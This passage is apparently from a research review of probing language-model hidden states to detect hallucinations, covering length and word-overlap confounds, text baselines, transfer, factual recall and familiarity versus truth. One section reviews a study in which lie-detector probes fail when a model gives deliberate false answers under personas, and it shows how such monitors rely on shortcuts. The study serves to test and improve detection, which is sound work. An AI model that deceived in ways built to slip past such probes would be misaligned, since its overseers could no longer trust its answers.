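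Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. In the first layer, "relevant" can mean little more than "identical or similar", because the queries and keys come from token embeddings and positions. In the earlier example of the bridge that opened in 1932, with each year split into two tokens, the answer "1932" ends in "32", which also occurs in the passage, while the answer "1951" ends in "51", which doesn't.

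Suppose a head compares this last token with 100 earlier ones, ignoring its attention to itself. If the matching token scores 5 and the others score 0, the match gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), about 0.60, and the entropy of the attention weights is about 2.5. Without a match, every weight is 0.01 and the entropy is ln 100, about 4.6. The head also adds the matching token's value vector to the residual stream with a weight of 0.60, so a linear probe on layer 1 could detect the match too.

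A head like this would miss an error built from the passage's own words. The passage about the bridge also mentions repairs in 1978, so the head would match the wrong answer "1978" as easily as the right one. CH-Wang and colleagues found that, at every layer, hallucinations that contradict the source were harder to detect than those that add to it. Word matching would produce that pattern, since added material tends to contain new words.

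The entropy result may come from the kind of token that ends each answer. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than its correct ones. If many of the hallucinated answers are full sentences, their last token may be a full stop, while a correct answer may end in a name or a number. Those tokens could spread their attention differently regardless of what the passage contains. Measuring the entropy only on answers that end in the same kind of token would test this.

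In grounded generation, overlap with the source is also part of what the hallucination label means. A statement about a 1951 opening is a hallucination because nothing in the passage supports it, and the absence of "1951" there is good evidence of that. A probe that detects the missing word is detecting a real but crude sign of the error, so it shouldn't be discounted like a probe that detects full stops. But overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. For example, a faithful paraphrase can share few words with its source. CH-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which common word-overlap metrics failed to track human judgements of faithfulness.

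### Answer length

Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets without source text, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets for prompts with five worked examples.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
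| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread, and its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector that uses a model's internal states can therefore largely be measuring length indirectly. EigenScore is not a trained layer probe, so the experiment shows that length is a usable cue but not that probes rely on it.

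Part of the correlation comes from how researchers assign labels. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and refusals have their own typical length and wording. The problem is more serious with ROUGE, a word-overlap score that many studies use to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold even when they were right, so training any probe on ROUGE labels pushes it strongly toward learning length. When Mistral answered real search queries without worked examples in the prompt, another measure of spread in the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.925 against ROUGE labels but 0.678 against GPT-4o-mini's labels.

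Length can also predict hallucination for a legitimate reason, because longer responses have more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing an error, a two-sentence response contains at least one error 19% of the time and a ten-sentence response 65% of the time. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, reports an extreme case in which hallucination rates rose from 35% for outputs of 173 to 413 characters to 97% for the longest fifth. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and 0.908 for one of them. A probe that learned only length would do well on such data, but it could not distinguish accurate reports from hallucinated ones of the same length.

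To control for length, Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length when testing the best of their observer-model probes. Across all pairs of responses, length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 and the probe had an AUROC of 0.894. They sorted the responses into ten groups by length and compared hallucinated with faithful responses only within each group, which removes nearly all of the effect of length. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.881.

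Their results by task also suggest that the probes rely on more than length. Length had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering but was near chance on summaries (0.515) and descriptions of structured data (0.482). The probes still did about as well on structured data (0.861 to 0.880) as on question answering (0.858 to 0.870).

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar check on another detector that uses hidden states. Length was informative, since the share of hallucinated outputs rose from 45% in the shortest quarter of outputs to 70% in the longest. But the detector's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 within each quarter. It fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth, an estimate based on only 31 outputs.

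These checks make it unlikely that good probes mainly detect length, but they apply less directly to layer 4. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes read layers near the middle of each network, and a shallower probe might depend more on length because it has fewer other cues. Repeating the comparison within length groups at every layer could test this without new annotation.

### How far can the text alone go?

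A text-only classifier is a broader control. It receives the same words as the language model but none of the model's hidden states, so it can use style, vocabulary and length together.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that wording explains most of the reported success in detecting hallucinations on several benchmarks. Their text baseline compares the words in each answer with those in the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that an internal-state method with a similar AUROC is only detecting differences in the text.

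The baseline doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it uses the reference answer, which a probe doesn't have. Correct answers taken from the dataset match the reference and hallucinated ones don't, so the baseline is almost being given the labels. Its score of 0.98 shows that wrong answers are worded differently from right ones. To show that wrong answers can be identified from their wording alone, researchers would need to train a classifier on the words of some answers and test it on others.

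Hussain and Kantarcioglu also reran one of their probes on HaluEval with answers the model generated itself, and its AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. The drop is worrying, but the rerun also changed the kind of error and how it was labelled. The paper's numbers need caution too. Another table gives 0.91 rather than 0.96 for the same probe on HaluEval with supplied answers, and the tables give both 0.55 and 0.89 for the medical dataset. The probe scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached 0.88 to 0.89.

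*PARALLAX* tested single-layer versions of the probe at different depths in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Scores rose from 0.741 at layer 16 to 0.898 at layer 68 on a mixed question-answering benchmark, and from 0.611 at layer 16 to 0.718 at layer 64 on TruthfulQA. Layer 16, a fifth of the way through the network, therefore has 61% of the best layer's gain over chance on the first dataset and 51% on the second. If the probe were reading only vocabulary and style, scores would probably rise less with depth, because averaging over the answer's tokens makes both readable from the earliest layers.

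Rathmayr and colleagues used a much stronger text classifier, a 396-million-parameter encoder that two of them, Kovács and Recski, had previously trained on RAGTruth to mark unsupported spans. The table compares it with their probe on a 14-billion-parameter observer.

| Task | Text classifier | Observer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.855 | 0.858 |
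| Summaries | 0.746 | 0.838 |
| All tasks pooled | 0.864 | 0.894 |

The baseline classifier wins where a claim can be checked by looking for the same words in a record, and loses by a wide margin on summaries, where paraphrase is common. But it is itself a transformer that processes the source and the response together, so its success doesn't prove that shallow cues suffice. A bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words occur, would test that better.

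For probes that read the prompt before the model answers, the obvious baseline is one that predicts from the question's text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with several such baselines, including one given the question's category. The share of correct answers varied widely by category, at 62%, 33% and 20%. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline overall, but 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds.

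The same probe did better at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, beating a classifier that used only the question's words by 7.4 points. So the hidden state contained more than the question's vocabulary, but little of the extra information concerned correctness. Yeom and colleagues' first-layer probes on multiple-choice questions may likewise have picked up little more than the topic.

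A text baseline is most informative when surface features of the test examples don't predict the label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording to test probes on a different problem, predicting which capabilities a user's request calls for. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. A hallucination benchmark could do the same by including long correct answers, short wrong ones, and errors made entirely of words from the source.

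### Transfer to new tasks and new kinds of error

A surface feature that predicts hallucination in restaurant descriptions may be useless for news. CH-Wang and colleagues tested this by training probes on one task and evaluating them on another. The table gives F1 scores for the probe that combines all layers.

| Trained on | Tested on news | Tested on dialogue | Tested on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
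| News | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Restaurants | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The other two tasks together | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Coin flip, tuned for F1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

On restaurants, no transferred probe beats random guessing, and on dialogue the gains over guessing are small. On news, however, a probe trained on dialogue scores 0.67, nearly as much as one trained on news. The paper's general conclusion that probes transfer poorly therefore fits restaurants and dialogue, but not news.

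CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that each probe may have learned features specific to its dataset, and that training on many more tasks might uncover a common signal. They also acknowledge that there may be no consistent signal.

The threshold could explain part of the failure. Unless the probe's precision was far below chance, an F1 of 0.06 means it flagged only about 3% of the hallucinated restaurant descriptions. The probe might still score hallucinated descriptions higher than faithful ones, but with nearly all of its scores below the cutoff. AUROC would show whether it does, but the paper reports transfer only in F1.

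They also compared errors that Llama-2 made itself with errors they had created by editing.

| Task | Trained and tested on model errors | Trained on model errors, tested on edited ones | Trained on edited errors, tested on model ones | Trained and tested on edited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

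The worst score, 0.17, was on summaries from a separate benchmark in which people edited reference summaries. Half of the edited summaries contain an error, so flagging all of them would score 0.67. The probe must have caught only about a tenth of those with errors. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's annotation instructions differed too much from their own.

The 0.90 and 0.94 in the same column are evidence against the simplest version of the surface-feature explanation. For dialogue and restaurants, the edits changed only the source, so faithful and hallucinated responses came from the same pool and could not be told apart by length or style. Probes trained on Llama-2's own errors still scored far above 0.67, so they must have used some information from the source, which reached the response tokens through attention.

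The early-layer signal may not reflect a comparison between the response and the source. Editing the source often removed attributes from a restaurant's list, so a probe could have associated short lists with hallucination. ChatGPT wrote the first versions of the dialogue edits and may have left traces of its style. To test for these effects, a control could shorten or rewrite the source without making the response unfaithful.

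In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on RAGTruth transferred better to another benchmark, HaluEval, but unevenly. Their AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so a missing task type can't explain why the probes did worst on summaries. The probes evidently learned some features that hold across datasets and some that reflect how RAGTruth's texts were written or annotated.

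### Layers 4 and 5 in a lie-detector test

These transfer experiments used either all layers together or a layer near the middle. The closest evidence comparing early and late layers comes from work on lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the one the model gives in its default role. The model is therefore able to give the right answer in these tests, whereas a hallucinating model may not be.

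The layer for each probe was the earliest one with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from the probe's own training set. This layer was usually near the middle of the model, but two probes used layers 4 and 5. The instruction probe is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The self-description probe uses the difference between the hidden states of "Yes" and "No" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?"

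Both designs let a probe classify examples by surface features of the text. A few layers of attention can carry information about the word "dishonest" from the instruction to the statement, and "Yes" and "No" already have different representations at layer 0. If the validation set has the same surface differences, a probe on an early layer will score well by using them.

The harder tests remove or reverse such cues. In some, the model gives false answers while playing a persona, such as a flat-earther. Pairing each answer with the prompt that produced it leaves the persona as a clue to which answer is false, so a stricter version puts the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt. Three further tests make the false answer more probable, make it the private belief of the character the model plays, or make it the only answer that follows a formatting rule. In the formatting test,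 the model must answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones almost every time. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the later layers, 22 and 36, by performance on a separate role-play dataset.

| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
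|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, each answer under its own prompt | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Personas, both answers under one prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer more probable | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| Character believes the false answer | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| False answer follows the format | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

Most of the early-layer scores are near chance, and two are clearly below it. The only one well above chance is 0.645, on the test where the prompt reveals the answer. So a good validation score at layer 4 or 5 was not evidence that the probe had found anything related to truth.

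Using later layers does not solve the problem, because they contain more abstract features, some of which are also shortcuts. At layer 22, the instruction probe does better on two tests but much worse on the formatting test, where it apparently scores obedience as honesty. At layer 36, the self-description probe gets every pair wrong when a character believes the false answer.

Changing the training data helped more than changing the layer. Two other probes in the study read layer 20. One was trained on plain true and false statements and scored 0.105 on the formatting test. The other, designed by von Klinski and colleagues, scored 1.000. Its training data added a third topic and questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. That comparison is somewhat circular, because the added questions target the same confusion as the test. But the score also rose, from 0.885 to 0.976,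 on personas with both answers under one prompt, a setup the training data did not imitate.

### Controls on the probe and the network

A few more controls could separate surface cues to hallucination from anything the network has computed about truth. The simplest is a layer-0 probe, which CH-Wang and colleagues' results don't include. Together with conditional probing, it would show what layer 4 adds beyond vocabulary and style, although that gain might still come from a phrase copied from the source.

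Another control is a randomly initialised network, which has the same architecture but no training. Its layers mix the tokens arbitrarily, but a probe can still recover something about which words occur and how many there are. If layer 4 scored 0.85 in the trained model and 0.80 in the untrained one, most of the early signal would require no learned knowledge. However, an untrained network has no heads that have learned to match words, so this control would also miss most of the overlap with the source. Neither CH-Wang and colleagues nor Aiersilan lists an untrained network among their baselines.

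Control tasks address the probe's own capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels, for example by giving each distinct word an arbitrary part of speech. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the control labels

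A probe can be selective, meaning that it does well on the real task and poorly on the random one, while detecting only a surface feature of the text. If wrong answers are longer, for example, a probe that detects length scores well on the real labels and no better than chance on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property in question. That would be a mistake for hallucination, because the random-label control rules out memorisation but not shortcuts such as length.

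Low selectivity is also ambiguous. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74% accuracy on random word labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real part-of-speech labels, although other tests in the paper had suggested that this probe was the least prone to learning the task on its own. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. Each random label depends only on which word it is assigned to, and hidden states encode that.

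A modified control task would work better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem with probes that predict whether a hidden state from a reasoning chain will help the model reach the right answer in another run. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the advantage of early positions but removes any other link between states and labels. The original probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

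The same design would suit hallucination probes, with labels shuffled among answers of similar length or questions of the same type. If a layer-4 probe scored 0.80 on the real labels and 0.66 on the shuffled ones, the feature used for grouping could not explain the 0.14 difference.

The most direct test of early layers would measure how well probes from each layer transfer to new tasks. If probes at layers 4 and 15 score about the same on the task they were trained on, but on a new task the layer 4 probe drops to chance while the layer 15 probe stays accurate, the early signal is mostly specific to the dataset. If both fall by the same amount, depth has little effect on transfer. CH-Wang and colleagues trained 80 single-layer probes for each task, and each probe could be run on the other two tasks' responses without further training. Reporting AUROC would keep a misplaced threshold from being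 mistaken for a missing signal.

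## Can early layers tell that the model does not know the subject?

Early layers might also predict an error without any information about the answer. A question usually names a person, film or city, and the first layers may retrieve what the model learned about it in training. If they retrieve very little, a wrong answer is likely, and a probe could detect this before the model starts its answer. Unlike a surface feature such as length, this signal depends on what the particular model has stored.

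The explanation applies mainly to closed-book answering, so it has little bearing on CH-Wang and colleagues' restaurant descriptions.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) recall facts. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

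At layer 0, "Beats" and "Music" have separate vectors, and neither identifies the company. Attention in the early layers combines them at the last token of the name.

Feed-forward blocks then add facts about the subject at that position. To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to the hidden state, which ranks the whole vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of subject-related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%. The researchers then switched off ten layers' contributions at a time and found that most of these tokens came from the early feed-forward blocks. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues had pointed to blocks nearer the middle.

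In the last step, attention heads at the end of the prompt select the requested fact. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject's name, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, such as "is owned by", cut it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first, then the information about the subject.

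Some associations exist in the token embeddings before any layer has run. When each token in a name was taken separately, the share of related words for the best token averaged 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. Averaging the name's embeddings gave only 4% and 12%. A pooling probe at layer 0 could therefore detect associations with individual words in the name, but not whether the model has stored anything about the full name.

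Other model families may store facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

### Early and late failures

A wrong answer can result from a failure of enrichment, where the feed-forward blocks do not supply the correct answer, or of extraction, where the later attention heads do not select it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two apart using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts. They ranked the vocabulary by each feed-forward block's output at the last token of the subject's name. If the correct answer reached the top 1% in at least one layer, they attributed the error to extraction. Otherwise, they attributed it to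 enrichment.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors | AUROC from enrichment errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 22% | 78% | 0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% | 0.65 |
| GPT-J | 27% | 67% | 33% | 0.84 |

The last column is this reference's own calculation, which assumes a probe that detects every enrichment error and performs at chance on the others. For Llama-2, that gives 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61, so even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would be a weak hallucination detector for this model on these prompts.

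The cutoff probably makes extraction errors look too common. A token with a random rank has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1% in any one layer. If the 32 layers were independent, it would have a 28% chance (1 − 0.99³²) of doing so at least once. The layers are not independent, which lowers the figure, but some answers will still pass the test by luck.

Yu and colleagues also ran a causal test by adding noise to the name until the model preferred the correct answer, then exchanging individual components' outputs between the noisy and original runs. The results again pointed to feed-forward blocks in the lower layers and attention in the upper layers. Enrichment errors tended to involve obscure subjects, while extraction errors often involved subjects more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one.

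Yeom and colleagues found a related pattern on short trivia questions. In 16% to 47% of the errors made by nine instruction-tuned models, the model gave a probability of at least 0.2 to a first token that could begin the correct answer. This share grew with model size, but it overstates how often the model knew the answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model wrote a matching first token and then continued wrongly, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", and a shared first name is little evidence of knowledge. In the rest, which made up 3% to 10% of all errors, the first token itself was wrong.

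### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a direct sign that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is inactive on most inputs.

The researchers prompted Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature at the last token of the name, they computed

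s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones has s = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. As an on/off detector, it would have an AUROC of (1 + s) / 2 = 0.85.

One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Every word in "20 Angry Men" is common, so the second feature must respond to the combination of words rather than to rare tokens.

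In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best features rose through the early layers, peaked at about layer 9 and then levelled off. Features in earlier layers were weaker and less consistent across the four kinds of name. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern.

This comparison could underrate the early layers, because it considers one feature at a time, while a linear probe can combine many weak ones.

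Recognising the name also differs from predicting an error. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguish right from wrong answers, using questions that the chat version of the older Gemma 2B did not refuse. The best feature, read from layer 13 of 18 at the end of the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The researchers had a sparse autoencoder for only this layer, so the result does not show where the feature first appears.

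### Estimating knowledge from a name

A probe can also estimate how much a model has stored about a subject without seeing any question. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by a name. They averaged the hidden states of the name's last token over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. They then trained a probe on this average to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly. The dataset contained 3,472 subjects with about five questions each.

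For six models, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a common measure of popularity, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. Similar probes trained on biographies written by two of the models predicted the share of correct claims, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77.

The popularity baseline is weaker than it needs to be. Page views differ by orders of magnitude, and a correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so a few very famous subjects can dominate it. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views instead, the popularity correlation on Vicuna-13B's biographies rose to 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66. The probe kept a clearer advantage in the other comparisons.

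Such a probe can't identify which fact is missing. It might correctly predict that a model will get 55% of its claims about Napoleon right, but it would give the same score to a question about his birthplace and one about his military academy.

### Predicting errors from the question

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe can predict an error from the question as a whole. Like Lee and colleagues' single-number probe, this one used only the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. It read those states at the last token of the question. The probe was trained on trivia and tested on other subjects.

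The comparison is a logistic regression trained on a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Question-text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
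| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible text classifier beat it for all six. A high score on the training dataset therefore doesn't require any information about what the model has stored.

The probe transferred much better to people and cities, as one would expect if it detects familiarity with the subject. But some of its advantage may come from the method, because a difference of averages has less freedom to fit its training questions than the logistic regression used on the text embeddings. Computing a difference of averages on those embeddings too would show how much of the advantage comes from the hidden states.

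Early layers generally did poorly in this study, and scores levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layers for trivia ranged from layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B to layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. One exception was Ministral-8B on the mathematics problems, where layer 2 did best, with an AUROC of 0.64. These problems have no famous subject to recognise, so that score more likely comes from their length or wording.

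### Unfamiliarity is not falsehood

A probe that seems to predict hallucinations before the model answers might be detecting a rare name, missing knowledge or an answer that will be false. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

| Prompt | Answer | Rare name? | Does the model have facts about the subject? | False answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Brenda Johnston | Portland | Ordinary words in an unfamiliar combination | No | Yes |
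| Birthplace of Barack Obama | Chicago | No | Yes | Yes |
| Birthplace of Barack Obama | Honolulu | No | Yes | No |
| Home country of an obscure person with an Icelandic name | Iceland | Yes | No | No |

The first two answers come from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Obama built his career in Chicago, so the two names often appear together in training text, and that association is strong enough to produce a wrong birthplace. It easily misleads people too, since the paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, when in fact he taught law there and studied elsewhere.

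Suppose a probe measures only familiarity and gives Obama 0.9 and the two obscure people 0.2 each. A detector that flags unfamiliar subjects then assigns a risk of 0.1 to both answers about Obama and 0.8 to the other two. Of the four pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer, it ranks one correctly (Portland above Honolulu), ties on two and gets one backwards (Iceland above Chicago), so its AUROC is 0.5.

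Suppose the dataset contains nine cases like Portland for every one like Chicago, and nine like Honolulu for every one like Iceland. The same detector then has an AUROC of 0.90. The whole improvement comes from the choice of questions, and the detector still contains no information about whether an answer is true.

In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' data, Mistral-7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. This was among the wrong answers that the probe rated most likely to be right. The correct answers it rated highest were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

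Cheang and colleagues measured how common such errors are, using 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the answer then depended strongly on the subject, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind from correct answers.

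| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last prompt token, last layer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Wikipedia page views alone reach an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors. For all of LLaMA's errors, in the proportions of this dataset, their AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48, or about 0.81, which matches many of the probe scores in the literature.

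Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Their sorting of the errors favours this conclusion, because they defined associated errors as those in which the model used the name at least as much as in an average correct answer. These errors were therefore bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. But the sorting does not explain why the probes on hidden states also did poorly, and those results are stronger evidence. Still, AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69 are above chance, so something beyond recall remains readable.

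The mix of errors depends on how well known the subjects are. In the least popular of Cheang and colleagues' three popularity groups, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors. A probe that relies on familiarity would therefore work worst on the subjects that people ask about most.

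### Tests that control for popularity

None of these studies compared known and unknown subjects of equal popularity layer by layer, but two of their experiments come close to a popularity-matched test.

The first is the comparison of associated errors with correct answers. Page views could not separate them in LLaMA, so the two groups were about equally popular, yet the probe on the name still scored 0.65. It must have used some information besides popularity, although not much. The result for Mistral-7B is less clear. Cheang and colleagues report 0.57 for the probe and 0.52 for page views in their main results, but 0.59 and 0.57 in a more detailed table, which leaves the probe almost no advantage.

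In the second experiment, Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. Average accuracy on questions about those subjects rose by 0.16, and the existing probe's score rose by 0.18. The subjects' names and popularity stayed the same, so the probe had responded to the new training.

The extra training also made the model worse on other subjects. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's score only went from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then copied the name's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers. This restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The name's hidden states still contained the facts, but the later layers no longer produced them. The probe's score reflected this stored knowledge and so overestimated how accurately the model would answer.

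### How early does familiarity become readable?

The signal appears at the name first and reaches the end of the prompt later.

| Evidence | Position | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Best features for known and unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | Last token of the name | Peak at about layer 9 of 26 |
| Shorter hidden-state vectors for unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B | Name | Largest gap at layers 10–15 of 32 |
| Stronger attention to known names, Gemma 2 2B | Last prompt token | Clear examples in layers 18 and 20 of 26 |
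| Best trivia probes, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Last question token | Relative depth 0.44–0.95 |
| Best trivia probes, Mrykhin and Malykh | Last prompt token | Median relative depth 0.58 |

The second row shows vector length. Compared with correct answers, the vectors were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors and nearly the same length for associated errors.

Information about the subject can reach the last prompt token only through attention. Cheang and colleagues compared the hidden states at this position across prompts. In LLaMA's early layers, the states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), whether the answer was right or wrong. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors, where less information about the subject had arrived.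 Small differences in the early layers could still be readable, but the first-layer scores in the larger Qwen3.5 models are unlikely to come from a lookup of the subject.

Familiarity with a full name cannot explain a strong single-token score at layer 0, because the model has not yet combined the name's tokens. At layer 1, attention has only begun to combine them. A pooling probe can detect unusual tokens at these layers, but token rarity is a surface feature of the text, so the probe would miss an unfamiliar title made of common tokens, such as "20 Angry Men".

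Layers 2 to 4 are harder to judge. Gottesman and Geva found that probes on the first three layers of LLaMA2-7B and Pythia-12B did clearly worse than probes on the upper-middle layers, whose correlation with accuracy was 0.64. But they also report p-values of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ for all the correlations in this comparison, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.52 with 694 test subjects. Probes on the first three layers would then reach at least four-fifths of the later correlation, far more than one would expect if familiarity became readable only near layer 9.

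Early layers may be detecting what kind of subject the name refers to. Pythia-12B answered 35% of questions correctly for the average subject, but between 54% and 67% for four subjects, including Rand Paul, whose hidden states strongly favoured the word "Senator". Film titles, football clubs and people's names are distinguishable after very little processing, and the questions about them differ in difficulty. An early probe could use that difference without retrieving any facts. Training and testing the probe on one kind of subject, with known and unknown names matched for page views and number of tokens, would show how much of the early correlation depends on stored knowledge.

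## Why does detection usually improve in the middle layers and fall near the output?

Familiarity with a subject isn't enough to distinguish "Obama was born in Honolulu" from "Obama was born in Chicago". The network has to retrieve the stored birthplace and compare it with the one in the text. Retrieval takes several layers in a large model, which is probably one reason detection keeps improving after the first few. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn the comparison itself.

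### Why would a model learn to represent truth?

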